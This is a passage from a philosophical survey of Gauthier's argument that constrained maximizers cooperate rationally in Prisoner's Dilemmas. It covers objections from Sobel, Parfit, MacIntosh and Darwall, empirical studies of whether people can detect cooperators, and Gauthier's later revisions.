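### Larger groups

Gauthier's argument also requires that constrained maximizers be able to exclude straightforward maximizers from the benefits of cooperation. This is easy between two people, since either can defect. In larger groups it may be impossible, even if everyone is transparent.

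Sobel describes a three-person Prisoner's Dilemma in which Row and Column are constrained maximizers and Level is a straightforward one. If all three defect, Row gets 2. If Row and Column cooperate while Level defects, Row gets 3, so by Gauthier's second clause Row should cooperate, and so should Column. Row and Column both do better by remaining constrained maximizers. If Row became a straightforward maximizer and defected, Column would expect only 1 from cooperating alone and would defect too, leaving Row with 2. But Level has no such reason to become a constrained maximizer. The other two can see exactly what he is like and still do better by cooperating, so he benefits without contributing. Gauthier had claimed that arrangements break down if they fail to exclude straightforward maximizers, but this case shows that they don't always.

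Uzan-Milofsky raises the problem with an Olympic example in which all the runners in a race agree not to take steroids, but one suspects that a rival will. The runner can't use one strategy against the cheat and another toward everyone else, because a person either takes steroids or doesn't. The same goes for paying taxes. A group may be able to keep cheats from using a shared benefit such as a road or a lighthouse, but this takes resources. Uzan-Milofsky also objects that Gauthier would then have replaced Hobbes's system of enforcement with a system of exclusion.

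Another problem in some two-person dilemmas is that mutual cooperation may not be the best the players can do if the reward for defecting alone is large enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If that reward were 5 instead of 3 in the table, tossing a coin to decide who defects would give each player 2.5 on average, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation. Mintoff notes, citing Sobel, that a reasonable bargain would then be for the lottery rather than mutual cooperation. Players without a shared coin can't do this. They could fall back on mutual cooperation, but only if 2 is close enough to 2.5 to satisfy the first clause, and Gauthier doesn't say how close an outcome has to be.

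### Whether the rule is circular

Sobel's "after you" objection from 1975 applies to the 1986 definition too. Even two transparent constrained maximizers may fail to cooperate, because each is waiting for the other.

The obvious repair is to say that a constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone she believes to be a constrained maximizer. Two of them who recognize each other then have to cooperate. Mintoff objects that this definition is circular, so it tells us nothing unless we already know what constrained maximizers are. Richmond Campbell suggested another property that distinguishes them from straightforward maximizers, which is being ready to return cooperation when moving second. If the other player has already cooperated, a constrained maximizer knows what to expect and cooperates, while a straightforward maximizer defects. This property can be described without mentioning constrained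 maximization, and people who detect it in each other can cooperate when they move at the same time.

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson wrote dispositions as computer programs that can inspect each other's code before they move. If each program has to run the other to determine whether it will cooperate, the process is circular and neither ever finishes. One solution is a program that compares its partner's code with its own and cooperates only if they match. Two copies then cooperate, and the code of a program that always defects won't match. This only approximates constrained maximization, because the program defects against any partner that follows the same rule but has different code.

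Danielson's programs also undermine the assumption that there are only two dispositions to choose from. His conditional cooperator cooperates with any partner that will cooperate with it, which is roughly what Gauthier recommends. His reciprocal cooperator cooperates with such a partner only if the partner would otherwise defect. Each program gets 2 when it meets a copy of itself, but with a partner that cooperates unconditionally, the conditional cooperator gets 2 and the reciprocal cooperator gets 3. So by Gauthier's own test, a disposition that exploits unconditional cooperators is better in a population that includes some of them. This disposition still requires a person to forgo some gains, but it is further from ordinary morality than the one Gauthier defends.

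### Can people tell who will cooperate?

Uzan-Milofsky complains that Gauthier says little about whether people can detect dispositions, or how they acquire this ability. The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested the first question in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Their subjects met in groups of three and talked for half an hour. Each then played a single Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two, choosing in private, and predicted the others' choices.

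About 74% of the choices were cooperative and 26% were defections. Subjects were right 81% of the time when they predicted cooperation and 57% of the time when they predicted defection, so they did much better than chance at picking out defectors.

This is good evidence of translucency, but Gauthier needs a particular degree of it. The percentages imply that subjects predicted cooperation from about 89% of those who cooperated and about 60% of those who defected. If we treat cooperators as constrained maximizers who cooperate whenever they expect cooperation, *h* is 0.89 and *f* is 0.60, so *h* is about 1.5 times *f*. With 74% of the population constrained and the payoffs in the table, *h* would have to be more than about 2.4 times *f* for constrained maximizers to do better. At the subjects' level of accuracy, they would do better only if they gained nearly four times as much from a partner's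 cooperation as they lost by cooperating themselves, and in the table they gain only twice as much.

The comparison is rough because the experimenters observed choices, not dispositions. Some people may have cooperated only because they liked their partners, and a constrained maximizer who distrusted her partner would have defected. People may also be easier to read after years of acquaintance than after half an hour.

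Later work supports the finding that people predict each other's choices better than chance. Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay ran three similar studies for *We Can See Inside* (2016) and combined them with the earlier replications. They concluded that people can make these predictions after a brief conversation, even when everyone knows that the game is coming and has a reason to deceive. But the effect can be small. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven showed subjects recordings of contestants playing a Prisoner's Dilemma on a television game show. On average, the subjects rated contestants who went on to cooperate as only 7 percentage points more likely to do so than those who went on to defect.

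Translucency may also explain cooperation without any constraint. In *Translucent Players* (2015), Valerio Capraro and Joseph Halpern consider people who think that if they decide to defect, their partner may notice and defect too. Suppose Row thinks Column would detect a decision to defect with probability *α*, and would otherwise cooperate with probability *β*. Cooperating is then worth 2*β* to Row, and defecting is worth 1 + 2*β*(1 − *α*). Row does at least as well by cooperating if *αβ* is one half or more, for example if *β* is 0.8 and *α* is 0.7. A straightforward maximizer with these beliefs would therefore cooperate. Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates even when she is sure that her partner will cooperate whatever she now decides.

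## If a disposition pays, are the acts it produces rational?

Suppose that Row is translucent enough to do better as a constrained maximizer, and that Column has recognized Row's disposition and decided to cooperate. Row can now get 2 by cooperating or 3 by defecting, and neither choice will change Column's decision. Gauthier says that Row should cooperate. But so far he has shown only that Row benefits from being disposed to cooperate. Concluding that cooperating is rational even when Row would get more by defecting is a further step, of a kind that Sobel had already refused to take in 1975.

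On page 186 of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier claims that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, then so are her choices. Darwall calls this the Inheritance Principle, since acts inherit their rationality from the disposition they express. For Gauthier, a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to get at least as much utility from their choices as they would with any other disposition. He still uses maximization as the test, but applies it to dispositions rather than individual acts. As in 1975, he defends this by saying that fully rational people can change the standard they use in deliberating.

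The words "fully rational" matter because some rules help people only by correcting for a weakness. A person prone to wishful thinking may do well to follow a rule that discounts their hopes, but Gauthier doesn't conclude that whatever the rule recommends is rational. The rational act is still the one a clear-headed person would choose. Row, however, reasons perfectly well and would still do worse as a straightforward maximizer.

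### Parfit's island

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit had already replied to the earlier version of the argument. He defends the Self-interest Theory against it. On this theory, the rational act is the one that would make the agent's own life go best. Parfit grants that the theory can be indirectly individually self-defeating, in which case it may be rational to acquire a disposition to keep agreements but irrational to act on it. The two verdicts are consistent because acquiring a disposition and acting on it are different acts. Darwall points out that utilitarians have long defended their theory in the same way. Someone who always aims at the best consequences may be incapable of love or friendship, and utilitarians reply that their theory concerns which acts are right, not which motives people should have.

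Parfit's main example has two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions perfectly. One has a bomb that could destroy the island. He has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and he uses this to enslave the other. The other man can escape only by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since threatening him would then be pointless. He does this and is free. Then the bomber has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The other man refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse to hand over the coconut.

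In *Morals by Agreement* Gauthier accepted that refusing was rational, but he later retreated. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, distinguishes three versions of the principle Gauthier might hold:

- **Version A:** It is rational to act on a disposition if you had good reason, when you acquired it, to believe that it would make your life go better.
- **Version B:** You must still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better.
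- **Version C:** You must have reason to believe that having it is making your life go better now.

Gauthier moved from A to B. B allows the man to hand over the coconut, since he can now see that becoming a threat-ignorer was a disaster. In Parfit's revised story, the disposition saved the man's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition has still done him more good than harm, so according to B he should refuse, even though he will be blown up.

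| Version | Original island case | Island case with the earlier rescue from death | Promise he could break secretly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuse | Refuse | Keep it |
| B | Give the coconut | Refuse | Keep it |
| C | Give the coconut | Give the coconut | Break it |

Version C gives the right answer in both island cases, but Gauthier can't use it. Being trustworthy benefits you while other people are deciding whether to deal with you. Once they have done their part, and if nobody would find out, you would be better off ceasing to be trustworthy just long enough to break your promise.

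Parfit concedes that B has some appeal for promises. If I have gained from being trustworthy, it makes sense to say that I should stay committed even when the commitment becomes a burden. But he sees no sense in saying that I should ignore a threat and die because ignoring threats once saved my life. This concession helps Gauthier somewhat, because he mainly needs to defend keeping agreements. But he would have to explain why agreements are different, and the Inheritance Principle doesn't mention them.

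In another of Parfit's cases, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but it is hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was. Darwall thinks Gauthier can agree, since the principle covers only dispositions to choose according to some principle of conduct, and the drugged man follows none. This seems a good answer, but according to Parfit, Gauthier instead called the drugged man's acts rational, on the grounds that they help convince the robber. Parfit replies by supposing that the robber saw the man take the drug and needs no further convincing.

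### Rational persons or rational acts first

Darwall thinks examples like these can't settle the dispute, because Parfit and Gauthier explain rational action differently. Parfit starts with an aim, that one's life should go as well as possible, and uses it to judge acts and dispositions separately, so there is no reason to expect the best dispositions always to produce the best acts. For Gauthier, what makes an act rational is that a fully rational person would be disposed to choose it. Some moral philosophers explain right action similarly, by asking what a good person would do.

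Darwall also finds a tension in Gauthier's position. Gauthier defines a rational person as someone whose dispositions yield the most utility, but if utility determines who is rational, it is unclear why it doesn't also determine which acts are. Gauthier could stipulate that "rational" acts are those a rational person would choose. But Row could still ask whether to perform them, and if utility is what ultimately matters, the natural answer is to take the 3. Darwall resolves the tension by describing the rational person without reference to utility, as someone who governs themselves by principles they could choose for everyone from an impartial standpoint. This solution abandons Gauthier's project of reaching morality from a starting point that a purely self-interested person would accept.

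### Can a theory recommend its rival?

Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with a dilemma for the idea that maximization can coherently recommend its own replacement. If straightforward maximization is correct, its rival is false. If it is incorrect, its recommendation is no reason to accept the rival, just as a false theory's recommendation to believe that the Earth is flat would be no evidence that it is.

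Dean replies that the two theories agree about which disposition to choose if a person chooses it before dealing with anyone. Mintoff and Franssen insist that other people are choosing their dispositions too, in which case the choice isn't parametric. Dean's reply may still hold, because two people who each expect the other to choose constraint both do best by choosing it, and the theories agree in that case too.

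Dean's reply defeats the dilemma, but he admits that it leaves open why being self-defeating should count against a theory. Parfit asks what would follow if it were in our interests to believe that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for us. That would give us a practical reason to acquire the belief, but no evidence that it is true. Gauthier imagines a demon who rewards people for their beliefs about rationality, and concedes that the rewarded beliefs could be false. Parfit adds that different people might benefit from contradictory beliefs, which can't all be true.

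Gauthier's argument can avoid using the theory it rejects if it doesn't appeal to the choice of a disposition. He calls that choice a heuristic device, and Darwall suggests reading him as saying directly that having maximizing dispositions is part of being rational. But the argument then has to assume that rationality belongs to dispositions first, which Parfit denies.

### Cooperation as a change of preference

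Gauthier wants a constrained maximizer's cooperation to be both voluntary and constrained. In *Two Gauthiers?*, Duncan MacIntosh (1989) argues that it can't be, whether the disposition to cooperate is a mechanism or a set of preferences. If it is a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, it makes Row cooperate when Row would prefer to defect. Row's behavior is then constrained but not voluntary, and the mechanism explains the cooperation without justifying it. If the disposition is a set of preferences, Row wants on balance to cooperate. Cooperation is then voluntary, but nothing constrains it, because Row is maximizing.

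In *Preference's Progress* (1991), MacIntosh also argues that Gauthier's principle doesn't even support cooperation consistently. Before Column decides, Row benefits from being a constrained maximizer. After Column has cooperated, that disposition only lowers Row's payoff by 1, so Row would now do better to become a straightforward maximizer. If it is rational to act on the disposition that is most beneficial to have, Row should switch and defect. Column can foresee this and won't cooperate. Row could prevent the switch by adopting a disposition that is impossible to give up, but the principle would still require Row to give it up.

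Dean finds this perverse, arguing that the best policy for a situation can't become the wrong one merely because that situation arises. MacIntosh agrees that the facts Row foresaw haven't changed, but points out that the effects of having the disposition have changed. Both are right about this. They disagree about whether Row should judge a policy by all its effects or only by those still to come, and maximizers have always judged acts in the second way.

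MacIntosh proposes instead that Row should change what Row wants. Suppose Row comes to prefer cooperating with people who have the same preference, strongly enough to outweigh the extra 1 from defecting. Adopting the preference maximizes by Row's old preferences, because it gets Column to cooperate, and cooperating maximizes by the new ones. No principle of inheritance is needed, and once Row has the preference, Row has no reason to give it up. Because the preference depends on what Column wants, not on what Column does, neither player has to wait for the other to act. It resembles the premium on keeping agreements that Sobel described in 1975, but it applies only to cooperation with people who share it, a condition Sobel's premium lacked.

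The proposal has two limits. MacIntosh accepts that people who can't acquire such a preference could cooperate only through a mechanism, and so not rationally. Darwall notes that a similar idea doesn't help someone who follows the Self-interest Theory. That theory concerns how well one's life goes over time, so wanting to cooperate now doesn't make cooperating rational if breaking the agreement would still be better for one's life as a whole.

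### Whether the Prisoner's Dilemma is the right game

Once Row prefers to cooperate, Row and Column are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Many game theorists think this is the only way cooperation could be rational. Mutual cooperation in the dilemma isn't an equilibrium, because each player has reason to depart from it, and they hold that such an outcome can't be stable among rational people. The economist Ken Binmore argues in *Playing Fair* (1994) that philosophers who look for a way to cooperate in the one-shot dilemma are analyzing the wrong game. People in real societies usually meet again, and in repeated games cooperation can be an equilibrium.

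Suppose that after each round there is a 2/3 chance of another, so that Row and Column play three rounds on average. If both cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good, each expects 6. Someone who always defects against such a partner gets 3 in the first round and expects 2 from the rest, for a total of 5. A straightforward maximizer now does better by cooperating with such a partner. But if both always defect, each expects 3, and a player who switched to conditional cooperation would expect only 2, so mutual defection is an equilibrium too. The philosopher Brian Skyrms makes this point in *The Stag Hunt* (2004). Repetition turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game like Sobel's fire case, where the problem is to reach the better of two equilibria.

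This may well be the better explanation of why people mostly keep their agreements. But it doesn't settle the question raised by Hobbes's Fool, who asks about the occasions when he won't meet his partner again and nobody will find out. The game theorists answer that he should defect on those occasions.

### From dispositions to ways of deliberating

Gauthier's next example removes any chance of future dealings. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he adapts David Hume's story about two farmers. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later, and we both do better if we harvest together. You will help me if you expect me to help you in return. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so once you have helped me, helping you would take work and gain me nothing. You can tell whether I am sincere. If I think a rational person would break the agreement, I can't sincerely assure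 you that I will keep it, so we both harvest alone.

Gauthier here considers the courses of action I can choose as wholes, and no longer argues that I should acquire a useful disposition. It would be best for me to give a sincere assurance and then break it. I could end up doing both, but I can't choose to do both, because giving a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it. The best course I can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. So a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes my life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it makes possible and those it recommends.

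This leads to a rule for keeping commitments. When the time comes to act, I should choose the best act compatible with my commitment, provided that I expect to end up better off than if I had made no commitment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row keeps an agreement if Column is cooperating, because Row then gets 2 instead of the 1 Row would have had without an agreement. If Column has defected, keeping the agreement would give Row 0, so Row may break it.

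Gauthier extends this view even to the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar who is very good at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The money depends only on your intention, so by morning you have no reason to drink, and since you know this at midnight, you can't form the intention. Kavka concluded that drinking would be irrational. Gauthier says you should drink, because you are better off ill with a million dollars than well without it, and you could get the money only by deliberating in a way that leads you to drink.

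The rule gives a different result for threats. Suppose we share the upkeep of a lane, and I threaten to let it deteriorate if you stop helping. If you stop anyway, carrying out my threat leaves me worse off than if I had never made it, since I would rather maintain the lane alone than have no lane. So carrying out the threat isn't rational, and I can't sincerely make it. Gauthier had previously argued that retaliating after a nuclear attack could be rational if the intention to retaliate had been a worthwhile deterrent, and he now withdraws that argument.

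This is the distinction between promises and threats that Gauthier needed, and it handles Parfit's original island case, in which the man who refuses the coconut dies and would have been better off enslaved. But Gauthier's rule doesn't handle the version in which the disposition had already saved the man's life. He would have died sooner if he had never committed himself to ignoring threats. Refusing therefore still leaves him better off than if he had made no commitment, so the rule requires him to refuse.

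It also excludes some useful assurances. In one of Gauthier's examples, I get 5 without your help. If you help me and I help you in return, I have a 0.8 chance of ending up with 8 and otherwise get 0. An unconditional assurance that I will return your help therefore has an expected value of 6.4 to me, but I can't give it sincerely because I will have reason to break it if I am unlucky. An assurance that applies only if I am lucky is worth 8 to you, and you can get 9 by not helping me, so you don't help and we both lose. Gauthier's remedy is to let people adopt general policies and judge each act by whether the policy as a whole has left them better off. This allows more assurances but also permits some threats again, though not what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would lose more if they failed than the entire policy could gain. He concedes that no account of deliberation can guarantee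 the best result from every point in time.

The new version answers Parfit's dilemma more directly than the old one because Gauthier begins with an aim and asks which way of deliberating serves it, without assuming that straightforward maximization is correct. He also argues that Parfit's separation of useful beliefs from true ones doesn't apply to acts. A useful belief can be false because truth doesn't depend on how we reason, but Gauthier denies that acts have a similar independent standard. In his view, which acts are rational depends on which ways of deliberating are rational, and those depend on the aim. His position is coherent, but it is Darwall's persons-first view with deliberation in place of character, and someone who thinks the aim applies directly to acts has no reason to accept it.

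MacIntosh's earlier objection also applies here. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* argues that once you have helped me, my intention to help you has served its purpose, and it is now most advantageous for me to intend not to help you. Gauthier's rule is meant to prevent this by limiting me to acts compatible with my earlier commitment. MacIntosh replies that my desires haven't changed, so if they gave me reason to make the commitment, they now give me reason to drop it.

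McClennen (1988), an ally of Gauthier's, had tried to meet this difficulty in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*. He describes a resolute person, who settles on a plan and whose preferences among acts then depend on that plan. Resolute Row would still rank 3 above 2 if comparing the outcomes separately, but having agreed to cooperate, Row prefers cooperating to defecting. McClennen therefore says that it may be misleading to call such a person a constrained maximizer, since they never act against their preferences among the available acts. This makes cooperation voluntary, but MacIntosh asks why Row should stick to the plan while still wanting the shortest possible prison sentence. McClennen answers that rational people who know each other to be rational advance their own interests by cooperating. That is true of the pair and is a good reason for making the plan, but Parfit and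 Sobel asked whether it is also a reason for Row to carry out the plan after Column has cooperated.

### Giving up maximization

In his last papers, Gauthier gave up maximizing as the standard for interaction and replaced it with what he called agreed Pareto-optimization. Under this standard, people look for an optimal outcome that each of them could agree to, and each does their part if the others can be expected to do theirs. He still held that maximizing is the right standard for someone choosing alone.

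This answers several objections. Mutual cooperation still isn't an equilibrium, but Gauthier now denies that rational people must reach one. A person who cooperates isn't holding back from maximizing, because maximizing was never the standard for that choice. MacIntosh's conflict between voluntary and constrained action therefore disappears. Parfit's dilemma doesn't apply if the new standard isn't justified by straightforward maximization.

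But the Fool judges every act by his own good, and Gauthier had hoped to show him his mistake by that same test. Gauthier can still tell him that people who follow the new standard get 2 each, while maximizers get 1. If that is the reason to adopt the standard, the Fool can adopt it when he makes the agreement, then ask again whether following it serves his own good when it is his turn to perform.
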